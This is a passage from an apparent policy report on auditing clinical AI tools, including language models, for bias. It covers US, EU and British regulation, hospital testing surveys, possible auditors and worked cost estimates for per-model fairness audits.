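The Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints and can review a hospital on its own initiative. It usually negotiates a plan to correct the problem, and can cut off federal funds as a last resort. Patients can also sue, but a patient will rarely know that a tool influenced a decision, let alone that its recommendation would have been different for another patient.

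Title VI is the main federal law against race discrimination by recipients of federal money. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals can sue under it only over intentional discrimination, not over policies that merely have unequal effects. Section 1557 borrows its enforcement methods from Title VI and similar laws, and courts have disagreed about whether the same limit applies to it. If it does, lawsuits over language models would be harder to bring, because the models' biases are almost always unintended.

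An executive order of April 2025 also told federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases based only on unequal effects. The order did not repeal 45 CFR 92.210. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down some provisions on gender identity in the 2024 regulation, but it also left 45 CFR 92.210 and the duties concerning race in place.

The rule was still part of federal policy in late 2026. HHS cited it that October as a reason for dropping a separate set of requirements, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). But the examples in the Office for Civil Rights' letter are all hypothetical, so they give hospitals little guidance on how much effort would satisfy an investigator or a judge.

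### Model cards under the HTI-1 rule

The requirements that HHS dropped applied to developers. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies electronic health record software. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) calls the certification program voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. According to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule*, certified products support care at more than 96% of US hospitals.

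The HTI-1 rule, which ONC completed in December 2023, made these developers give users a model card for each predictive tool they supplied. Since January 2025 the card has had to contain 31 source attributes. They include who built and funded the tool, its purpose and limits, the data it learned from, how the developer validated it and how the developer would maintain it. Several concern fairness directly:

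- whether the tool uses race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs
- how well the training data represent the intended patients
- what the developer did to make the output fair and control bias
- fairness results on the developer's test data and on outside data
- how the developer monitors fairness after release

The rule required disclosure but did not require tools to meet a particular standard of fairness. For some attributes, including fairness on outside data, a developer could comply by stating that it had no information. Developers also had to analyze and reduce the risks of each tool, including risks to fairness, and publish a summary of how they did so.

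The definition of a predictive tool was broad. *Taking a closer look at ONC's AI transparency regulations* (2024) quotes it as technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Mondaq's *ONC final rule on health data, technology and interoperability focuses on AI* concludes that language models would probably qualify under it if a developer of certified software supplied them for decision support.

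Under that condition, if a hospital bought an assistant from another company, the developer of its record system did not have to provide a model card for it, even when the assistant's advice appeared inside the certified software. The other company did not have to provide one either, unless its own product was certified. A hospital could therefore get a card for the sepsis score that came with its record system but none for a language model it later bought from another company.

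### Why ONC removed the model cards

In December 2025, ONC proposed abolishing the model cards as part of a rule called HTI-5 (Healthcare Dive, 2025). The proposal would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. According to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026), the final rule of October 2026 removed only 14 and revised seven, but it still abolished the model cards.

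According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), developers will no longer have to display source attributes, keep them up to date or follow the rule's risk-management requirements. The change takes effect on December 28, 2026.

ONC wrote in the proposal that it had "no publicly available evidence" that the cards had improved patient care, for example by getting untested algorithms removed. This is a weak argument, because developers had been supplying the cards for less than a year. In that time, few hospitals could have requested a card, rejected a tool because of it and published the result.

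Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC gave three more reasons in the final rule: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the civil rights rule. HHS expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, not just the cards.

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the staff who choose tools, negotiate purchases and oversee safety needed the cards, and that clinicians were never the main readers. This answers ONC's first reason fairly well, because a hospital decides whether to buy a tool long before a doctor could look at its card.

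ONC's appeal to other regulators is also less convincing than it sounds. The FDA does not review many decision-support tools. The civil rights rule does cover them, but under it hospitals are expected to find out what inputs their tools use, and the cards contained that information. ONC's own *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) had told clinicians to ask their leaders and software developers to show them the source attributes, and noted that the information could help them comply with the rule.

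After December 28, a hospital will have the same duty to look for discrimination but a weaker right to information about a model, though it can still ask for that information in a purchase contract. The loss to patients is harder to judge, because a developer could fill in every attribute on the model card for an unfair model. The card might have helped an auditor choose what to test, but the auditor would still have had to test the model.

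### Which software the FDA reviews

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and monitors.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's notes or a clinical guideline.
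- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not directly to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads an X-ray is a device, while software that matches a note to a published guideline may be exempt. The FDA also gives weight to urgency, because a clinician with only seconds to act can't review the software's reasoning. Its 2022 guidance gave an alert for stroke or sepsis as an example of a device. In January 2026 the agency loosened part of this guidance. It said it would generally not enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one option makes clinical sense, provided the software meets the other conditions.

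Language models don't clearly meet the last of the four conditions. A model can write a clear explanation for any advice, but the explanation may not describe what led to the advice. A clinician who reads that a patient's mild symptoms justify a weaker painkiller can check the symptoms, but can't see whether the patient's race also influenced the model. If a US clinic used an assistant like AI Consult, its developer could argue that the assistant is exempt because it reads text and gives a professional its reasons. The red alerts, which are meant to stop serious errors, would weaken that argument.

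The exemption also depends on what the maker says the product is for. A company that sells a general-purpose model for summarizing documents has not necessarily sold a device, even if doctors use it to suggest diagnoses. So two hospitals could use the same underlying model for the same purpose, one through a device the FDA has reviewed and the other through a product it has not.

### What FDA review shows about bias

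Most AI devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the developer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Newer kinds of device need a fuller review. In either case the FDA examines a particular product, so a company can't get clearance for language models as a class or for everything it makes.

Nonbinding draft guidance from the FDA, issued in January 2025, recommends that developers of AI devices describe how well their data represent the intended patients and report performance by sex, age, race and ethnicity. The guidance concerns equal performance across groups rather than equal treatment. FDA reviewers can ask for such results when they judge whether a device is safe and effective, but their review does not include a compulsory fairness test with a fixed pass mark.

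If a company sells a device without the clearance it needs, the FDA can send a warning letter, seek a court order or have the product seized. Hospitals that only use a device rarely face such action. A hospital that builds its own tool or changes a product's purpose is in a less certain legal position because it begins to resemble a manufacturer.

### Planned updates and generative AI

A developer normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This process would be slow for AI products that developers retrain often, so in 2022 Congress allowed predetermined change control plans. In these plans, developers describe the changes they expect to make, how they will carry out and test each one, and the benefits and risks they foresee. Once the FDA has authorized a plan, the developer can make those changes without seeking another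 clearance.

A plan might, for example, allow a developer to retrain a sepsis alert on each hospital's records if the new version still catches a stated share of cases. The developer could also limit how much performance may differ between patient groups, and the FDA could ask for such a limit. Fine-tuning made some models fairer and others less fair in the tests described earlier, so if the FDA authorizes a plan that checks only overall accuracy, a permitted update could make a fair device unfair.

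The FDA does not regulate updates to software that falls outside device law. The model-card rule requires certified developers to disclose how often they update and recheck their tools, but that requirement is about to end.

The FDA has begun to consider whether generative AI, which includes language models, needs different treatment. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on the technology's "unique risks" and promise (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). The paper invites comment and creates no duties. Patients, health care providers and device companies sent hundreds of responses (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

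Groups representing health care providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports their argument that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. This argument is stronger for the model alone than for the deployed configuration, which includes the hospital's own prompt and data.

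### State laws

US states have passed many laws on AI in medicine, most of which require notice to patients or human review. California, for example, requires health facilities to include a disclaimer when they use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters, unless a licensed professional has read the message. Another California law forbids health insurers from using discriminatory AI when they decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. That law does not prescribe a bias test or cover hospitals' own decision-support tools.

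Texas has a more general law, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which since January 2026 has banned developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the act, an unequal effect alone does not prove intent, so a counterfactual audit that found a ten-point gap in pain treatment would not by itself show a violation. The state attorney general enforces the act and must first give the company 60 days to correct the problem. Texas also requires health care providers to tell patients when their care involves AI.

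Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, went furthest on paper. It required developers and users of AI in important decisions, including health care decisions, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Users also had to assess each system's effects every year and after a substantial change. But the law exempted many recommendations that a health care provider must act on before they affect a patient, which would have excluded much clinical decision support.

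The legislature postponed that law, and Colorado's requirements remain unsettled. In October 2026 business groups asked the attorney general to reconsider his proposed rules on AI in consequential decisions, saying the rules might conflict with other laws and left too little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. A federal executive order of December 2025 criticized Colorado's law by name and created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

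The California Attorney General (2026) also tried to influence federal policy, writing to ONC about the proposed removal of the model cards and describing the cards as a response to the spread of automated tools trained on health records. A state that wanted to restore the cards could try to require them from companies that sell to hospitals there, though such a law might face a federal challenge.

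### The European Union

The EU regulates more decision-support software as a medical device than the United States does. Its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, has no exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least to class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes, and to a higher class if an error could cause serious harm. From class IIa upward, a notified body, an independent organization designated by a national government, must assess whether the product complies, so the developer's own declaration is not enough.

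The developer must supply clinical evidence that the software works for its intended purpose and patients, and must keep monitoring it after sale. An assessor could reasonably ask whether the software works as well for women as for men, but the regulation does not explicitly require a bias test or set a limit on differences in performance between groups.

Hospitals that make devices for their own use can avoid review by a notified body, but they must follow the general safety requirements, have a quality management system and show that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. This exemption could become important as hospitals install open-weight models on their own servers. A hospital that sets up such a model to suggest diagnoses has probably become its manufacturer, with duties it may not have expected.

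The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds rules on bias. It treats an AI product as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it, as it does for most clinical decision-support tools. The developer of a high-risk system must examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. Before sale, the developer must test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and the technical documentation must cover possible discriminatory effects. Developers may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, under strict conditions.

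The AI Act comes closer than the other laws described here to requiring an audit of each model. It applies to each system, and the notified body that checks the device also checks compliance with the act. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, unless the developer planned for the change in the original one. But the act doesn't set an equivalence margin or require a particular test. A developer could choose a lenient threshold, or measure accuracy by group without ever running a counterfactual test. How strict the requirement becomes will depend on technical standards and the notified bodies.

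Hospitals must follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. A hospital that turns a general-purpose model into a high-risk system, for example by setting it up to triage emergency patients, takes on the developer's duties as well.

The EU AI Act specifically lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. Before a public hospital first uses a listed system, it must assess how the system could affect patients' fundamental rights, including which groups it could harm and what the hospital will do if that happens. The hospital must therefore consider discrimination in advance, but it can do this in a written assessment without testing the model.

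None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The act originally set them to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as triage and in August 2027 for AI in medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates of December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed that most of the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices, which would remove much of what the act adds for clinical tools.

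Once the duties apply, national authorities will be able to order a noncompliant system off the market and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Until then, device law and older equality laws protect patients in the EU. The equality laws already ban racial discrimination in health care, including rules that seem neutral but put one group at an unjustified disadvantage.

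### Great Britain

Great Britain still bases its device rules on older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. Under the British rules, much decision-support software falls into the lowest risk class. The developer of such software registers it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and itself declares that it meets the requirements. The MHRA has said it plans to move many of these products into higher classes, which would require an independent assessment.

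In England, the National Health Service (NHS) also has two mandatory safety standards for health software, one for the developer and one for the organization that installs it. The second requires a hospital to identify how the software could harm patients, reduce those risks and complete a written safety case before the software goes live. The hospital has to do this for each product in its own setting, as a per-model audit would require. Biased advice could count as a hazard, but the standards don't set out a fairness test.

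Equality law puts more pressure on British hospitals than device law does. The Equality Act 2010 bans direct discrimination and unjustified indirect discrimination in public services. It also requires public bodies, including NHS hospitals, to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination when they make decisions, and a court can review whether they did.

The Court of Appeal applied this duty to an algorithm in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). The police had used facial recognition software in public places without checking whether it made more errors for women or for people from racial minorities. The court held that they had broken the law by never trying to find out, but it did not rule that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, and the court accepted that a company might have commercial reasons for doing so. It held that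 this did not relieve the police of the duty, which they could not delegate.

The ruling suggests that an NHS hospital can't rely on a vendor's assurance alone when a tool might plausibly treat racial groups differently. A general claim about language models would probably carry even less weight, since the court wanted the police to satisfy themselves about the particular software they used. But the ruling concerned facial recognition in policing, which is a different technology in a different public service. Due regard also only requires a hospital to inquire and consider what it finds, so a hospital that audited a model, found a small disparity and gave good reasons for using it anyway might well comply.

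### The rules compared

The table summarizes the main rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who must comply | Tools covered | Required before use | Bias test for each model? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Section 1557, 45 CFR 92.210 | Hospitals, insurers and others with HHS funding | Any tool that supports clinical decisions; extra duties if inputs measure a protected trait | Reasonable efforts to identify and reduce risk, continuing during use | No; testing is one option | Civil rights investigations, loss of federal funds, some lawsuits |
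| US HTI-1 model cards (end December 28, 2026) | Developers of certified record software | Predictive tools they supply | Disclosure of 31 attributes and risk management | No; disclosure of fairness results, where available | Loss of certification |
| US device law | Device developers | Software outside the Cures Act exemption | FDA clearance or approval for most AI devices | No fixed test; draft guidance recommends results by group | Warning letters, court orders, seizure |
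| Texas AI act | Developers and users of AI | AI in general | No approval; providers must tell patients about AI in their care | No; bans intentional discrimination | State attorney general |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Device developers, and hospitals that make their own | Nearly all software for diagnosis or treatment decisions | Assessment by a notified body, with an exemption for hospitals' own devices | Not explicitly | National authorities can restrict or withdraw products |
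| EU AI Act, high-risk duties (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Developers, with lesser duties for hospitals | Most AI medical devices, and emergency triage | Checks of data for bias, testing and conformity assessment | Yes, for each system, but with no set method or pass mark | Withdrawal from the market, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| British device rules and NHS safety standards | Developers and NHS organizations | Medical software and health IT systems | Registration, and a written safety case in England | Not explicitly | MHRA for devices; NHS for its standards |
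| British Equality Act 2010 | Public bodies, including NHS hospitals | Any tool used in a public service | Due regard to discrimination | Not explicitly, but *Bridges* requires inquiry into the particular software | Court review, discrimination claims |

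## Who could carry out the audits and what they would cost

No law yet requires an audit of each model, so US hospitals decide for themselves whether to test their tools for bias. Most test at least some of them, but small and independent hospitals test less. A law requiring audits would have to specify who does the work and who pays.

### What hospitals test now

The best evidence comes from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association, a trade group. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Nong and colleagues analyzed the 2023 answers of 2,425 hospitals. According to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works, about 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on local data, but only 44% had tested them for bias.

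Healthcare Dive reported that hospitals with high operating margins and those in a health system were more likely to test their models, and that Nong warned of a "growing digital divide". Hospitals that built their own models also tested more than those that used models from their electronic health record vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. This difference matters because 79% of hospitals with predictive models got at least some of them from their record vendor.

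The 44% counts only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models. Another 29% had tested some or a few (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). By 2024, 57% had tested all or most of their models and 17% had tested some or a few. Hospitals that already tested had become more thorough, but few new ones had started. Another 21% didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for bias.

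The table gives the share of hospitals with predictive models that had tested all or most of them for bias.

| Type of hospital | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multihospital system | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 30% | 31% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% |
| Nonprofit | 38% | 55% |
| Government-owned | 35% | 43% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 41% | 47% |
| Uses the leading record vendor | 45% | 64% |
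| Uses another record vendor | 42% | 45% |

The gap between system hospitals and independent hospitals grew from 16 points to 31 in one year. Independent hospitals are also much less likely to use predictive models (37% did in 2024, compared with 86% of system hospitals), so fewer of their patients are exposed to an untested model.

These figures probably overstate how much fairness auditing takes place. Each hospital decided what counted as testing for bias, and the survey's only example was equal false-positive rates. A test on data from anywhere in the hospital's health system also counted, so every hospital in a chain could answer "yes" because of one test at headquarters. That may be why for-profit hospitals, most of which belong to chains, report so much testing. Only about half of hospitals answered the survey.

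### Little evidence on language models

In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals used generative AI within their record system, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025). A year later, 61% did, and 77% used generative AI in some form, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). More than half (54%) used some kind of AI for clinical decision support.

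Nobody seems to have published how many of these hospitals test their language models for bias. The American Hospital Association asked about this testing in its *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), giving biased wording and different usefulness across subgroups as examples of bias. Richwine and colleagues analyzed the same survey but do not report the answers to that question.

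Some indirect evidence suggests that the early users of generative AI were not the most careful hospitals. Everson and colleagues counted how many of three practices each hospital applied to most of its predictive models: testing accuracy, testing bias, and monitoring after installation. Among hospitals that were using generative AI or planned to within a year, 78% of those with one practice had already started, compared with 50% of those with all three. But the figure for hospitals with none was 59%, so use did not fall steadily as the number of practices rose. For-profit hospitals probably explain part of the low figure among hospitals with all three, since they report a lot of testing and most of them had not yet started.

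Vendors cannot test everything that hospitals run. Of the hospitals using generative AI, 29% said they had developed some of it themselves. Richwine and colleagues think this mostly means adapting commercial models, for example by writing prompts. Vendors may never have seen the configurations these hospitals use.

### Five possible auditors

The table compares five arrangements for carrying out an audit.

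| Auditor | Access to the model | Access to local patients | Expertise | Independence | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full, including training data and planned updates | Little | Strong on the model, weaker on local care | Low | Developer, and customers through the price | Whoever the developer chooses |
| Hospital | The installed tool, but often not the weights | Full | Strong in some large systems, weak elsewhere | Moderate | Hospital | Hospital |
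| Independent laboratory | Whatever the developer allows | Patients of partner hospitals | Strong, and grows with each audit | Depends on who pays | Developer or hospital | Depends on the contract |
| Accrediting body | Usually none | Through the hospital's own reports | Strong on procedures, limited on models | Fairly high, though hospitals pay its fees | Hospital | Public sees the certificate, not the data |
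| Public agency or shared registry | Whatever law or contracts grant | Only if hospitals contribute data | Needs to be built up | High toward vendors, but exposed to politics | Taxpayers, or fees | Potentially everyone |

A developer can test a model before any hospital buys it, give every customer the same result, and plan for updates because it knows when they are coming. But a developer that chooses its own test cases and equivalence margin can choose them so that its model passes. A regulator could set the margin and supply the cases, but it would have to keep some cases secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them.

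Only the hospital can test its deployed configuration, or run the tool silently on its own wards, without outside help. But *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations*, a 2024 article on AI and health equity, notes that hospitals often lack the necessary staff and processes. A hospital also has reasons to avoid a thorough audit. It may already have paid for the tool, and a written record of a disparity could be used against it in a discrimination case.

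### The Coalition for Health AI's laboratories

Independent laboratories seemed for a while to be the likely auditors in the United States. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a nonprofit whose members include hospitals, technology companies and startups. In December 2023 its leaders proposed a national network of "assurance labs" that would test AI tools against common standards, and described the labs as a "shared resource", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*.

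CHAI's plan to certify the laboratories would have answered several of the objections to private auditors. The laboratories would all have followed the same standards, and their results would have been public, according to CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI*. The draft rules drew on ISO 17025, the main international standard for testing laboratories, Miliard reported in *CHAI*. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, spoke of roughly 30 laboratories across the country and promised the first two by the end of 2024.

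Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that about 80 people from member organizations met in October 2024 to discuss the plan. They were still asking who the laboratories' customers would be, who would pay, and how poorer hospitals would get the results. CHAI dropped the plan early in 2025. Anderson now calls the plan a mistake, saying that CHAI had expected hospitals to want tests before they bought a tool but found that they cared more about monitoring tools already in use.

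That is evidence about what hospitals will buy, but it doesn't show that testing before purchase is less useful to patients. A hospital that buys an audit bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to patients and to other hospitals using the same model. Weak demand is therefore to be expected, and it suggests that there will still be few laboratories unless someone requires or subsidizes their work.

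CHAI turned to "assurance resource providers", private companies that help hospitals manage their AI or validate models. One of them, BeeKeeperAI, comes close to the original idea. Two medical schools, Icahn in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta, supplied it with patient data. Different vendors' heart failure algorithms can run on the de-identified records in a secure environment. This solves much of the privacy problem, but a hospital in rural Kansas still wouldn't know how an algorithm will perform on its own patients.

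The new scheme is less independent than the old one. Under CHAI's *Assurance Resource Providers*, the developer approves the parameters that the performance report must meet, and publishing the results is optional. CHAI's funding also raises a question about independence, since some startups share revenue with it instead of paying a membership fee. In February 2026, one of the companies told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI was rebranding the program and had asked them to stop calling themselves certified.

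Other organizations are starting to fill this gap. The American Heart Association is building a smaller laboratory with the company Dandelion Health to validate predictive tools for heart disease. URAC, an accrediting organization, and the Consumer Technology Association have announced certification programs. A hospital may soon have several competing certificates to choose from, and a vendor could seek whichever is easiest to get.

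### Accreditation by the Joint Commission

The Joint Commission accredits most US hospitals, and Medicare accepts its accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets federal conditions. In 2025 the Joint Commission issued guidance on the responsible use of AI, developed with CHAI, and in June 2026 it launched a certification for health care organizations. The certification covers five areas: governance; data management; risk and bias reduction; monitoring and validation of safety performance; and a combined area of transparency, education and training (HIT Consultant, 2026).

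Certification is voluntary and applies to the hospital, not to individual models. An inspector can check that a hospital has a procedure for assessing bias, that someone is responsible for it, and that staff followed it for the tools they bought, but doesn't normally run the models. A hospital with a weak procedure or too wide a margin could therefore be certified and still use a tool that would fail a counterfactual audit.

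Accreditation still has a big practical advantage because inspectors already visit hospitals. If the Joint Commission required a per-model audit for accreditation, most hospitals would have to arrange one even without a new law. The Commission could also accept results from a qualified laboratory and check only that the laboratory had tested the configuration the hospital uses. Small hospitals would then need much less expertise, but someone would have to run the laboratories.

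### Public agencies and registries

A public agency could test models without needing vendors or hospitals as customers. In October 2025 the US deputy health secretary and the head of the FDA rejected the closest thing to this, writing that they would "not force taxpayers to fund assurance labs". They also accused CHAI of trying to act as a regulator. They objected partly on grounds of accountability, because officials can't easily control a private group that vets products on the government's behalf. That is a fair concern about CHAI, but it doesn't apply to an agency that does the testing itself.

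The National Institutes of Health has run pilots for a shared AI assurance laboratory. According to the NIH, researchers now often rely on custom tools and spend time on costly, duplicated work. The laboratory would serve biomedical researchers, not hospitals buying products, but hospitals face the same problem of duplicated work. In England, Bone (2026), in *Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body*, reported that the NHS Race and Health Observatory called in September 2026 for racial equity to be built into AI across the health service.

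A registry is cheaper than an agency with its own testers. It would collect audits done by others and let a hospital look up the model, version and settings it planned to use. CHAI previewed a public registry in June 2025 with the backing of 36 health systems and AI partners, according to its slides. Anderson told Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* that CHAI's model cards do not require companies to reveal intellectual property and that high-level descriptions of the training data are enough.

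That compromise makes vendors more willing to take part, and an auditor doesn't need a model's weights to run a counterfactual test. Optional publication is a more serious weakness, because if vendors publish only the audits they pass, a registry will make the whole market look fairer than it is. To prevent this, a registry would have to list every audit before it began, as drug trial registries do, and show which ones never reported a result.

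### Checklists, contracts and the division of responsibility

Until someone builds such a system, a hospital's main source of power is its choice of what to buy. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) advises the executives who make that choice. It assigns specific decisions to specific leadership roles so that someone is answerable for each. It includes an equity audit checklist to complete before procurement, sample contract clauses, and a tiered approach for small systems and for safety-net systems, which treat many poor or uninsured patients. Runquist also considers how the advice holds up as federal requirements shrink, a change that makes contracts more important. The paper's evidence is mostly about bias against Black patients, so a hospital would have to extend the checklist to other groups.

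Two publications from 2026 suggest what such a contract could contain. *Governing Evidence in Contentious Times*, a framework for public health leaders, calls for vendors to test performance across relevant groups, for public plans to fix problems, and for explicit rights to audit a system and withdraw it if it fails. *Digital self-management for chronic disease care*, a review from October, adds clear rules on model updates and, for language models, bias monitoring and surveillance after installation. For a per-model audit, a hospital would also want the vendor to identify the exact version, give notice before changing it, allow thousands of test requests, and let the hospital share the results. Some of these terms cost the vendor little. A large health system can probably get them, while a 20-bed hospital may have to accept the standard contract.

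A tiered approach could adjust the amount of audit work to a hospital's size while protecting patients equally. A large system might run the full audit and a silent trial. A small hospital might rely on another organization's full audit of the same model, then run a short check on its own installation. Letting small hospitals just trust the vendor would be dangerous, because safety-net patients are often the ones a biased tool would harm.

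In a November 2026 issue brief, the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, assigns distinct duties to physicians, developers and the organizations that install clinical AI, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The AMA argues that doctors can't be the last safeguard for patients when other people control much of how a tool is built and installed. The AMA has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but experiments in which clinicians followed biased advice support it.

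*When Innovation Leaves People Behind*, a September 2026 article on commercial digital health, divides responsibility for fairness more specifically. Developers produce representative evidence, regulators examine performance by subgroup, and health care organizations consider equity when buying tools and monitor the effects afterward. Each duty goes to the party with the information to carry it out. This division is least clear for the deployed configuration, which the developer and the hospital build together, so their contract should state which of them tests it.

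### What one audit costs

Running the model is the cheap part. An audit of 400 cases, with eight identities and five repeats of each version, takes:

400 × 8 × 5 = 16,000 model calls

If each of the audit's 16,000 calls sends the model a 5,000-token patient note and gets a 500-token answer, the audit uses 80 million input tokens and 8 million output tokens. At assumed prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the calls cost $400 + $200 = $600. If each call sent a 50,000-token record instead, the total would be $4,200. A hospital that runs the model on its own server would avoid these charges, but the audit would use computing time on that server.

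The repeats are worth this small expense because they reduce the number of cases needed. With one run per version, the fair model in the earlier example needed about 690 cases at a five-point margin. Averaging five runs cuts this to about 140 if the flips are purely random. In a real audit, some flips will be consistent responses to particular cases, and repeats can't average those away, so 400 cases is a sensible compromise.

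Published figures for the labor are scarce. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that one of the country's best-resourced hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. That spending covers all of the hospital's AI governance, and he didn't name the hospital or break the figure down, so it doesn't show what a fairness audit alone would cost.

The estimate below is therefore only illustrative. It uses assumed hourly rates, including overheads, of $150 for clinicians and reviewers and $100 for data analysts.

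| Task | Assumption | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 16,000 calls | – | $600 |
| Checking the cases | Two clinicians, 10 minutes for each of 400 cases | 133 | $20,000 |
| Checking the coding of answers | Two clinicians, 2 minutes for each of 800 answers | 53 | $8,000 |
| Running the test and analyzing it | Data analyst | 120 | $12,000 |
| Agreeing the margins and reviewing the result | Eight people, 4 hours each | 32 | $4,800 |
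| Preparing local records and outcomes | Data analyst | 150 | $15,000 |
| Confirming outcomes in patients' charts | One clinician, 15 minutes for each of 300 charts | 75 | $11,250 |
| Total | | about 564 | about $72,000 |

The model calls make up less than 1% of the total cost, so cheaper AI will hardly change the price of an audit unless it also replaces some of the people. The largest uncertainty in the cost is how much text clinicians have to read. If the tool's output is an alert color, software can count the answers and people need to check only a few. If a clinician had to spend a minute on each of the 16,000 answers, that step alone would take 267 hours and raise the total to about $104,000. The 300 charts are too few to show that the tool performs equally well for a small group of patients.

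For a large hospital, $72,000 is a modest addition to the price of a major software purchase, but the total rises with the number of tools. A company that helps hospitals manage AI told Fierce Healthcare that health systems were going from 50 tools to 100 and then 300. Fully auditing 50 tools would cost about $3.6 million, not counting repeat audits after updates. But many of those tools handle billing or scheduling, and only those that influence clinical decisions would need this kind of audit.

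### One central test and a short local check

Most of this work can be done once for all hospitals, including the clinicians' check of the 400 cases and the agreement between experts and patients on the margins. In the estimate above, everything except the two tasks that use local records could be done centrally, for $45,400 per model.

Each hospital would then rerun 100 of the cases with its own prompt, settings and connected data. With the same identities and repeats, this takes 4,000 calls and costs $150. Allowing 30 hours for an analyst and 20 for a clinician brings the local check to $6,150. If N hospitals share the central test:

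cost per hospital = $45,400 / N + $6,150

The table applies this to 50 hospitals that use the same model.

| Arrangement | Total cost | Average per hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Every hospital does a full audit | $3.6 million | $72,000 |
| One central test and 50 local checks | $353,000 | $7,100 |
| The same, with record checks at five hospitals | $484,000 | $9,700 |

The middle row costs so little partly because it includes no test of performance on real records. The last row adds the cost of some of this testing, with the two record-based tasks run at five hospitals. Those five should include a safety-net hospital and a rural one. If they were all large university hospitals, the other hospitals would be relying on results from patients unlike their own, as happened with the Epic Sepsis Model.

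Like the short test after an update, the local check can only show whether the installed tool behaves much as it did in the central test. If it doesn't, the hospital needs a fuller, more expensive audit. Hospitals can share the cost of the central test only when several of them use the same model. A hospital that is the only user of a fine-tuned open-weight model would pay for the whole central test. With the local check, its total would be about $52,000, excluding any record work.

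Someone also has to pay for the central test without controlling its result. If vendors hire their own laboratories, a laboratory that fails too many models may lose customers. A regulator could instead charge vendors a fee, pool the money and choose the laboratory for each model. The fee could be small compared with a vendor's sales, and a 20-bed hospital would pay only for its local check.

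## Arguments for and against a legal requirement

If hospitals share a central test, most of them could afford a fairness audit, but that alone doesn't justify making it compulsory. The argument for a legal requirement has five premises:

1. Models differ in bias.
2. General fairness claims can't predict which models are worse.
3. An audit can detect the difference.
4. Detecting it changes which models hospitals buy or how they use them.
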